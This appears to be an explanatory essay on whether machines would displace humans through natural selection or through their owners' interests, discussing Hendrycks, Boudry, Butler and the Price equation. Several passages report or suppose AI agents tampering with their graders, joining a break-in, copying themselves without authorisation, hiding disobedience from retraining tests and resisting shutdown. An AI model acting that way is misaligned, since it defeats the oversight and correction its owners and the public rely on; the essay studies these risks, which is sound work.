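# Would machines displace humans through natural selection or through the interests of their owners?

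## The question and the two explanations

Machine dominance is a state in which machines do most of the valuable work in an economy and make most of the consequential decisions, regardless of who benefits. It does not exist today, but advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led economists, biologists and computer scientists to ask how it might come about. There are two main explanations. On the selection account, competition puts the machines and organisations that spread fastest in control, whatever anyone intended. On the ownership account, machines do what their owners or commanders want, so machine dominance amounts to rule by a small class of people.

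The difference matters in practice because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a deliberately hopeful story about a laboratory named OpenMind. It discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it at a price that discourages anyone from building a rival version, and so shapes the character of nearly all such machines. This outcome would reassure someone worried about selection, since little competition remains to weaken the safeguards. But Hendrycks has to add that OpenMind's researchers are all trustworthy and that power does not corrupt them. Without that assumption, the story describes exactly what believers in the ownership account fear. Breaking OpenMind into fifty competing firms would disperse its power but restore the competition that weakens safeguards.

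### Agents, alignment and competition

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a chain of its own actions, such as writing and running code, sending messages or buying things. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how an agent might be given more and more responsibility in a company. A chief executive lets it draft emails, later hands over the whole inbox, and after some months without errors gives it access to the bank accounts and asks it to plan a marketing campaign. Agents already do skilled work on a large scale. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the developer OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

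Alignment means making a system pursue what its principal, the person or body it acts for, wants. Developers cannot yet guarantee alignment. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

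An agent can be perfectly aligned under this definition and still serve no one but its principal. If it works for a landlord, it serves the tenants only as far as the landlord cares about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and applies it to economies and states as well as to AI systems. A country could therefore have obedient machines and a badly aligned economy.

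Competition between firms gives managers a reason to let AI agents make decisions. Checking every machine decision slows a company down, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. They add that companies employing people must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI labour carries few such costs.

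States compete too. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023), an opinion article, imagines two AI-run countries whose citizens no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' every pleasure. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, and grows stronger. It might then conquer its generous neighbour and eventually dispense with its own humans. The thought experiment assumes that citizens give back nothing worth the expense and that no alliance or military stalemate protects the generous country in the meantime.

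### What it means to outcompete humans

The word "outcompete" covers losses of quite different kinds, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Machines have replaced human labour for centuries, one narrow task at a time, and people have moved on to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues use the calculator to show why AI may break this pattern. The calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still had to understand when and how to apply it. A system that can handle both the calculation and the reasoning behind it leaves people fewer tasks to move on to. Workers then lose their wages and the leverage of being able to strike.

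Machines can replace human decision-makers even when those people keep their salaries and titles. In Hendrycks's example, the chief executive survives as a largely nominal figure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Under this definition, people who hand a task to a machine or temporarily have little influence are not permanently disempowered if they keep a realistic way to take decisions back.

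Machines can also take resources that humans need, a result Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. If AI operations can outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, the prices of those resources rise, and people may be unable to afford necessities even while the economy grows by every usual measure.

These losses can occur separately. A shareholder who loses a job to software may keep both income and influence for life, and a firm may let an algorithm set all its prices while it employs thousands of people. The loss of resources seems to require more, because somebody has to hold the money the machines use to outbid everyone else. That could be the machines' owners or, as Kulveit and colleagues allow, AI systems that effectively own themselves. The selection and ownership accounts differ over which outcome is more likely.

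### The selection account and the ownership account

Natural selection, in the broad sense that applies outside biology, occurs when the members of a population vary, pass on their traits, and are copied or kept at different rates because of those traits. Nobody has to intend the result. Hendrycks applies this idea to AI, arguing that corporations and armed forces adopt the agents that perform best. Agents with weaker constraints often perform better because they have more options. Competitors copy the successful designs, and after many rounds the most influential agents are those that deceive, gather power and protect themselves from shutdown. Owners who dislike this and hold back lose ground to those who go ahead.

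Defenders of the ownership account can grant that machines will be obedient, and many of them worry for that reason. The LessWrong forum essay *Extreme power concentration* supposes that researchers solve the alignment problem and AI reliably does what its operators want. The operators then need other people less and less, and could run states that are unaccountable to their citizens. A profile of the same problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, argues that automation lowers the value of human labour, which strengthens any small group with a large AI workforce. Such a group could seize existing institutions or grow rich enough to make them obsolete.

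In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation will probably bring ever-increasing wealth inequality. Patel's own summary of the essay describes the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies".

Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, makes the same case about the present in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*. Jones's evidence is commercial surveillance, in which companies collect personal data, train AI on it and use the results to influence what people do. This is good evidence that owners will turn machines against the people who use them, but it is little evidence of whether owners could keep control of machines far more capable than today's.

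The ownership account covers the people who command machines as well as those who own them, because a person may legally own a machine without being able to direct it.

| | Selection account | Ownership account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | At first people, under pressure from rivals; later the machines that spread best | The people who own or command the machines |
| Who gains? | Whatever spreads fastest; owners may profit for a time | Owners and rulers, and anyone they choose to support |
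| What could stop it? | Measures that keep rivalry from rewarding ruthless designs, such as common rules, safer built-in motives and cooperation between competitors | Measures that spread or limit command, such as wider ownership, taxation and legal checks on firms and rulers |

Both processes could happen at once. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* predicts that AI will enter the world through hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations. The owner would grow rich while people without AI lost their livelihoods. The owner would also supply a desire to dominate, which the machines may lack.

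An argument from selection can even lead to a conclusion close to the ownership account. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms that evolved by natural selection tend to want control because they had to look after their own survival and that of their offspring. People, however, keep the AI systems that satisfy their users, so selection favours submissive and even sycophantic systems and gives them no reason to want power.

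If this is right, selection puts machines under their users' control. But a submissive agent can still do harm by obeying its user. Hendrycks imagines an irresponsible company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law".

### Butler's machines and Joy's fork

The idea that machines evolve by being useful goes back at least to *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Butler's letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a kingdom of life with its own lines of descent. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. According to Butler, "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. This is closer to livestock breeding than to evolution in the wild, since people choose which machines to build again.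 Yet Butler concluded that humans would in time become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, because people make machines more powerful and more self-regulating when it suits them, and more and more people spend their lives tending them.

Butler offered one comfort. Machines would treat people kindly, because they depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young.

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to test whether AI systems' dependence on humans would secure kind treatment. Each lineage of AI systems divides its effort between helping humans and copying itself. If all lineages share the benefits of a thriving human population, those that help lose to free riders, because helping leaves less effort for copying. But systems with the same underlying software and infrastructure may all break down together, and if humans give priority to restoring the lineages that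 helped them, helping insures a lineage against such a failure. When humans provide only this restoration, selection favours no helping at all if their accuracy in identifying helpers falls below a threshold. It also favours none, even with perfect identification, if AI systems' ability to restore themselves rises above a second threshold. In the model, then, dependence alone is not enough to secure kind treatment. The model does not establish how accurately real people would reward the right systems.

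Butler returned to the subject in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machinery. Its citizens were persuaded by *The Book of the Machines*, whose imaginary author fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine. The continuation, *The Machines*, adds that people cannot just stop using machines, because steam power has allowed the population to grow and suddenly withdrawing it would bring anarchy.

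The same chapter contains an early form of the ownership account, in which a second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are merely extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. But some people have more of these limbs than others. The writer classifies men by their horsepower and observes that only millionaires have the full set.

Neither side can cite Butler as an authority, because he rejected the idea that machines would supplant the human race. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called it an "obviously absurd theory" and said he meant the chapter to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurdity plausible.

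The choice between machines that make the decisions and an elite that commands the machines reached a wide audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay quoted a passage on this choice from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book identified the passage's author only on the next page, as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

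Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. Machines could end up making all their own decisions without people surrendering or machines rebelling. People would let machines decide because the results are better, until the system became too complex for human minds and turning it off would amount to suicide. If people keep control instead, the average person controls a car or a personal computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else, use propaganda or biological techniques to lower their birth rate until they die out, or care for them kindly and reduce them to the status of domestic animals.

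These two outcomes match the two accounts only roughly. Kaczynski explains machine rule entirely by human dependence on machines, with no role for competition. He also presents the outcomes as alternatives, although an elite could control the machines for decades and then gradually become as dependent on them as everyone else.

Joy next quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argues from competition. Moravec writes that when a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. He argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by competing with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford them. Moravec grants that no such market exists. Governments collect taxes, and they could support people lavishly on what robots produce, perhaps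 for a long while. How long would depend on whether governments could still tax the robot industries, and on whether the people in charge of those governments still wanted to.

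## What natural selection means when applied to machines

Butler wrote about watches driving out clocks, and Moravec compared robot industries to mammals invading a continent. Both assume that natural selection can act on things that have no genes and do not mate, which evolutionary theory allows. But the same theory covers dog breeding, where people choose which animals reproduce, and the spread of drug-resistant bacteria, which nobody intends. So we can't infer from the fact that machines evolve who, if anyone, controls the result.

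### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) set out the three conditions for natural selection, broadly defined: variation, heredity and differential fitness (different rates of survival and reproduction). A machine's fitness is the rate at which people or other machines copy it, imitate it or keep it in use.

| | Variation | Heredity | Differential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
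| AI models | Different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), designs and training data | A new model starts from an older one's weights, data or design | Developers build on some models and retire others |
| AI agents | Different instructions, memories and tools | New copies keep the instructions, memories and tools | Companies run more copies of some agents and delete others |
| Firms | Different rules about what machines may decide | New branches and imitators keep the rules | Some firms grow and attract imitators, while others go bankrupt |

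Heredity is the condition for natural selection that today's agents are most likely to fail. An agent that learns to flatter a user in one conversation and then loses its memory has varied but passed nothing on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to test whether a system can "become a lineage" by checking whether its prompts, memories, tools or adapters (small add-on sets of weights) persist from one copy to the next.

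Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not require any particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. Resources do not have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the population. An AI system could likewise come to dominate a population without taking anything from its rivals.

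The speed of reproduction also matters. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines two types that each leave two offspring per parent, but one reproduces sooner. The faster type takes over, although counting offspring per parent shows no difference. Hendrycks similarly argues that the number of generations matters for AI, rather than the number of years, and that software could go through many generations in a few minutes.

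Lewontin's original wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which Godfrey-Smith considers too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings an advantage. Likewise, a trait that helped agents spread last year could be common this year even if it no longer helps them spread.

### The Price equation

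The three conditions do not tell us how fast a population will change, or even whether it will. The Price equation, which bears the name of the geneticist George Price, splits the change into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a number that describes a trait, and z̄ is its average in the population. Fitness, w, is the number of copies that a member leaves, and w̄ is average fitness. Δz is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. Δz̄ is the change in z̄ from one generation to the next.

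The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with a high z tend to leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The second term is the effect of imperfect transmission, which averages the differences between parents and their copies, giving more weight to parents with more copies.

Suppose 75 of 100 agents defer to humans (z = 1) and 25 do not (z = 0). Deferring agents leave an average of 1.0 copies each, and non-deferring agents leave 1.2. The next generation has 75 deferring agents and 30 others, so average fitness (w) is 105/100, or 1.05. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.75 − (1.05 × 0.75) = −0.0375. Dividing this by average fitness gives the change in the deferring share, −0.0357. The share therefore falls from 75% to about 71.4%, which matches a direct count of 75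 out of 105. At this rate it would be about half after six generations and about 7% after twenty.

So far every copy has matched its parent, so the second term is zero. Suppose the owners retrain 12.5% of the non-deferring copies to defer in each generation. That converts 3.75 of the 30 copies on average, which brings the number of deferring copies to 78.75 out of 105, or exactly 75%. The second term is then +0.0357, which cancels the first. If the owners retrained more than a sixth of the non-deferring copies in each generation, non-deferring agents would eventually disappear.

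Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealthier people have more children, and their children tend to be wealthier than other people's. But children also tend to be slightly poorer than their parents, by just enough to keep the distribution of wealth the same, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. In the same way, retraining could keep a company's share of obedient agents constant while selection favored disobedient ones. The company might conclude that there was no selection against obedience, and discover its mistake only when it cut the retraining budget and the share fell.

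Owners can also change the first term by choosing which traits lead to more copies. If they renewed fewer contracts for agents that don't defer, so that each left 0.9 copies on average instead of 1.2, the share of agents that defer would rise to about 76.9% without any retraining. Owners under pressure from rivals may not want to bear the costs of either measure.

The equation holds whatever the fitness values are, so it gives no reason to think that agents which ignore people would leave more copies.

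### Methodical, unconscious and natural selection

Darwin distinguished kinds of selection by how deliberately anyone chooses. Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?* that *On the Origin of Species* begins with methodical selection, in which breeders pick parents to produce the traits they want. Darwin then describes unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals or plants and so change the breed without planning to. He turns last to natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

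All three of Darwin's kinds of selection have counterparts in AI. A laboratory that tests ten candidate models for honesty and releases the best one is selecting methodically. Customers who keep paying for the assistant that flatters them are selecting unconsciously, since none of them intends to make flattering assistants more common. Selection would be natural in Darwin's narrow sense if programs copied themselves from server to server and the ones that avoided deletion became common.

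Lewontin's conditions cover all three, and so does "natural selection" in the broad sense. Godfrey-Smith holds that the contrast between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. Variation does not have to be random, but selection explains less of the outcome when variation is already directed towards it. Boudry and Friederich accept the broad definition but think it is a poor basis for prediction. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets it, then draws a conclusion about selfish machines that would follow only from blind selection, which has no chooser.

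They are right that the definition alone is not enough to predict character. But unconscious selection does not fit neatly into either of their categories, because people make every choice and the result may still be something none of them wanted.

### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith later proposed that populations can be Darwinian to different degrees. A Darwinian space is a kind of graph whose axes are features of a population, with the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution in one corner and marginal cases further away. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of the book that introduced the idea, Dennett lists five of the axes: how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how much variation there is, how much members compete to reproduce, how smoothly small changes lead to better designs, and how much a member's success depends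 on its own characteristics.

A low value on each axis weakens selection in a different way. If inheritance is too unreliable, improvements disappear faster than they accumulate. If few small changes improve a design, the population gets stuck with poor designs. If success depends little on a member's own characteristics, the population drifts at random.

AI would occupy an odd position in such a space. Digital copying is almost perfect, so most variation has to come from other sources, such as engineers, who often change a great deal at once. A model's success may also depend little on its own traits, since one that comes preinstalled on a popular phone will spread even if a rival is better.

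Boudry and Friederich stress two further differences. First, AI systems inherit features from other lineages as well as from their own predecessors, because companies borrow one another's methods. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes how a language model might go further, by predicting what function it needs and finding the code for it. The second difference, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important, is that engineers have foresight. They partly understand what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep.

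A population can also become more or less Darwinian over time. The cells of an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with one another. Inside the body they mostly stop competing, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing, though cancer cells start competing again. A population of AI systems under close human direction is therefore a weak case of Darwinian evolution today, and could become a stronger one if that direction lapsed.

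### Domestication and breeder settings

An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. For example, people have bred many dogs for meekness, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete.

Domesticated machines can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it builds. For anyone worried about the owners of machines, perfect domestication is the problem because it leaves those owners in control.

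*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder setting, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Its digital organisms copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter and faster programs evolved first, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and then hyper-parasites. Ray had not designed any of these relationships, although the organisms lived inside an enclosed virtual computer.

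Current AI research is harder to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are modified further. Boudry is right that people set the criteria, but selecting only for coding skill leaves the agents' obedience to chance.

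The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape the models' fitness that the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, an example of Darwin's unconscious selection in which thousands of people improved crops without any central programme. Both descriptions fit, because people may control every act of copying even though no owner controls the population.

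Another dispute is whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that breeding has made domesticated animals easier to control. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them or escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than before. The comparison is weak, because skill at chess gives a program no means of resisting its owner. Skill at breaking into computers might provide one, and the agents that tampered with their grading system at OpenAI had some of that skill.

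Breeders also have to judge a system mainly by its behaviour. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller et al., 2026) calls this "phenotypic" evaluation and argues that it can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The institute's statement adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

This could happen among the 100 agents. Suppose that one of the 25 non-deferring agents and all its copies behave well in the test that triggers retraining. They are never retrained, so this line grows by 20% per generation while the whole population grows by about 5%. Its share of the population would double in roughly five generations, and the owners' records would list these agents as deferring.

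### Viruses, products and successive models

Computer viruses come closest to feral software, since they copy themselves without permission, but most are poor examples of evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that these viruses spread at different rates but have no source of mutation, so every copy of a virus is identical. A few viruses alter their own code. For the rest, a human programmer has to write each new version.

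Unlike ordinary computer viruses, the self-replicating programs on the research platform Avida evolve. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains that they mutate and compete for memory and processor time, and the fastest replicators come to dominate. An escaped AI agent could fall anywhere between a virus and an Avida program. Müller and colleagues report that language models have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and they add that evolution did not produce this ability. Exact copies of such an agent would be feral but would not evolve. If the copies could rewrite their own instructions and pass on the changes, they would meet all three conditions for natural selection.

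Product lines in a market meet the conditions as well. Products differ, new versions descend from old ones, and buyers decide which lines continue. But the lines of descent merge, because companies combine features from their own earlier products with features from other companies' products. Humans control reproduction throughout. Buyers mostly select unconsciously, while the companies that anticipate their tastes select methodically.

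The replacement of one AI model by the next is the least Darwinian of these cases, although it looks like descent with modification. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4. As Boudry and Friederich observe, GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and leaving varied offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes present systems as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain a system and keep the improvements, which resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics that Darwin's predecessor Lamarck proposed.

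The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two terms. The first is selection, measured by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and the second is change between parent and offspring. A single model that its developer keeps updating is a population of one, so the covariance is zero and all the change comes from the second term. Selection occurs when a laboratory trains several candidates and keeps one, or when customers move from one company's models to another's. A claim that "AI is evolving" may therefore refer mainly to a developer's redesign of its model or to competition between designs that no single developer directs.

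### What is the unit of selection?

Anyone making such a claim must also choose which population to count, and there are several candidates. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes a replicator, which passes on its structure through copies, from an interactor, which interacts with its environment as a single unit and so affects which replicators spread. In animals, the standard examples are genes as replicators and whole organisms as interactors.

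A model's weights are a good candidate for the replicator, since a computer can copy them exactly. Most customers never see the weights and deal only with a product, which combines them with instructions, an interface and a price, so the product is the interactor. A model might spread because of a discount, and any dispositions in its weights would spread with it.

A trait can spread without the weights that first carried it. If one company trains a model on the output of a rival's flattering model, the new model learns to flatter without receiving any of the rival's weights. Counting models would then be misleading, because flattery could become universal after all the models that started it had gone out of use.

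Companies are also units of selection, and their owners' wealth rises and falls with them. They fit the role awkwardly, since a firm that doubles in size has not clearly reproduced. Still, companies decide which products to build and which models to run, so selection among companies can outweigh selection among the models they own.

Selection can also work on several levels at once and in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles multiply faster than normal ones inside the cell. A fungus with only abnormal particles dies, which keeps the mutant from taking over. Similarly, agents that exaggerate their results might win more computing time inside a company, until the company makes so many bad decisions that it loses its customers. When the Price equation is applied to companies, its second term covers the spread of exaggeration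 inside each company, and its first term covers the loss of market share.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment showing that an outside chooser can restrain selection among individuals by selecting among the groups they belong to. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which together look yellow. The green cells grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, they picked 30 of the 60 communities to seed the next set of wells. When they picked at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities closest to yellow, the mixture survived, although green cells still had the advantage inside each well.

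A regulator that licensed only companies with deferring agents would be trying something similar. But the bacteria could not reach a new well unless a researcher moved them, so the regulator would need comparable control over the computers and money that companies use to expand.

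## The argument that selection favours machines that disregard people

Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, so AI developers could presumably do the same with machines. Hendrycks argues that they probably won't, even if nobody sets out to build a malicious machine. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will vary, they will pass on their traits through copying and imitation, and some will spread faster than others.
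2. Competition between companies and between states will leave people little real choice over which systems survive.
3. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the forces that make some animals cooperate will not make machines cooperate with people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

The more familiar argument for worrying about AI is instrumental convergence, the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect itself and seek power because both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Hendrycks's argument depends only on which machines become common, not on a machine's own reasoning. Maarten Boudry, one of the argument's main critics, considers this an advantage. He writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that instrumental convergence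 rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related, while natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures.

The first premise is the least controversial. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but complain that Hendrycks never makes clear where the variation will come from. The source matters because copying errors and small tweaks would let a trait build up gradually, as in animals, whereas a redesign from scratch could remove it in one step. Hendrycks would reply that the conditions only establish that selection occurs. Its strength depends on how many different systems there are, how quickly they adapt and how fiercely their users compete.

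### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps to spread the information that an organism or machine carries, often to the detriment of others. The behaviour need not be intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. Similarly, an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a human being. So does a system that helps only other AI systems, because they carry information similar to its own.

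This definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating breeders with floppy ears and fluffy fur. The description isn't false, but it adds nothing to the observation that people like cute dogs. Under the same definition, a popular spreadsheet program that puts bookkeepers out of work would also count as selfish.

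Hendrycks also acknowledges that selfishness does not always involve seeking power or even self-preservation. An agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for them. The conclusion is therefore worrying only if selection favours particular kinds of selfish behaviour, such as deceiving people, gathering power at their expense or making shutdown difficult.

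### Weak and strong side-constraints

Hendrycks expects selection to favour machines that disregard people mainly because of side-constraints, the rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. A strong side-constraint is "never break the law", while a weaker one is "don't get caught breaking the law", perhaps with an exception for cases where the profit exceeds the fine. An agent with the weaker constraint can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it also has options that it may seldom use but that let it do better when they give it an advantage.

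Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn a company an extra $200, and the authorities detect one shortcut in ten. If the fine is $1,000, the average penalty is $100, so an agent with the weak constraint takes the shortcut and gains $100 on average. If the fine is $3,000, the average penalty is $300, so the agent obeys the law and earns as much as its law-abiding rival. A higher fine can remove the advantage of the weak constraint, but it can't give the strong constraint an advantage unless the agent with the weak constraint misjudges the odds.

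The law-abiding agent could still win if customers valued the constraint itself. A bank might pay more for an agent that never commits fraud than for one that commits it whenever it is profitable, since the bank could be the victim. But the bank would have to tell the two apart, and under high fines they might behave identically for years.

One of Hendrycks's own examples shows customers rewarding safety. Microsoft gave its browser, Internet Explorer, a large advantage by making it necessary for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. People abandoned it anyway, partly because it had a reputation for poor security. But these users were protecting themselves, and it's less clear that they would have given up a browser that endangered only strangers.

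Hendrycks argues that selection can favour self-preservation in AI systems even if they break no rules and have no desire to survive. If a company uses one system that is easy to switch off and another so tightly integrated into its operations that removing it would be disruptive, the company is more likely to remove the first. Systems like the second therefore become more common.

### Kinship, reciprocity and morality

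Animals do sometimes help one another, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would lead machines to help people.

Reciprocity works when a helper can expect something in return, either from the recipient or from others who hear about the help. People can currently help AI systems in return by maintaining them and supplying them with electricity. Hendrycks expects such help to become less valuable as machines become more capable, until people have about as much to offer machines as ravens have to offer people. Machines might still trade favours with one another.

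Selection can favour helping relatives because they often carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, it does so if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) If r is close to zero, selection will not favour helping even when the benefit is large and the cost is small. Hendrycks observes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want machines to treat them as people treat cows. Two copies of the same AI system would be almost perfectly related, so if kinship has any effect, it should lead machines to favour each other over people.

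Selection between groups doesn't help people either, unless groups that include people outperform groups made up entirely of machines. It can also make animals more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and viciously attack members of other troops.

Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent machines will be more moral. That would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and machines act on them. A machine that discovered the truth of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, might decide to replace people with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same energy.

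These arguments are convincing, but only about cooperation among creatures that nobody breeds. Sheepdogs are useful because generations of shepherds kept the pups of useful dogs. People could breed helpful machines in the same way, without relying on kinship or moral insight. The weakness of the other mechanisms matters only if people have lost control over which machines get copied.

### Minimal and blind selection

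Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks shifts from minimal selection, which includes dog breeding, to blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They expect people to breed AI systems for docility. In support, they quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted that systems that didn't do what people want would be "severely unfit and soon die out", while those even slightly better at serving people would multiply.

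Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, which explains why the paper sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. People who choose AI systems often can't choose the ones they would like. A company that has to match its rivals will pick whichever agent keeps it competitive, so competition in effect determines the choice. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

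Hendrycks adds in the appendix that developers who breed unselfish agents can't stop others from breeding selfish ones. If selfish agents are more competitive, some other developer will build them. Careful developers may also act too late. Hendrycks compares this problem to the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security and which nobody can now shut down and redesign.

This answers the charge of confusing two definitions, but it makes the argument depend on facts about markets and armies that can't be derived from evolutionary theory. If every buyer is under pressure to choose ruthless agents, selection favours those agents even though a human being signs each order, but the same theory predicts docile machines if the pressure is to choose docile ones.

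Boudry and Friederich agree that competition can produce results no company intended. They also agree that a selfish agent that understood how people were selecting it would try to hide its selfishness. But they find this argument close to circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. A truly Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to increase gradually over many generations, without developers ever noticing and selecting against it effectively.

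It is fair to call the argument circular when it begins with a scheming machine. This objection is weaker against the argument from side-constraints, in which the first ruthless agents exist because a customer asked for them.

### Aviation, nuclear power and industrial disasters

Boudry and Friederich look at how competition affected two older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, so airlines publicise their safety records and investigate every accident thoroughly. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

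Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting its accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that rival companies would sacrifice safety to build cheap reactors quickly.

Hendrycks also cites aviation, but as an example of successful regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve each new aircraft design before it enters service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. But aviation rules are "written in blood", since regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. Hendrycks wants AI regulators to act before disasters happen.

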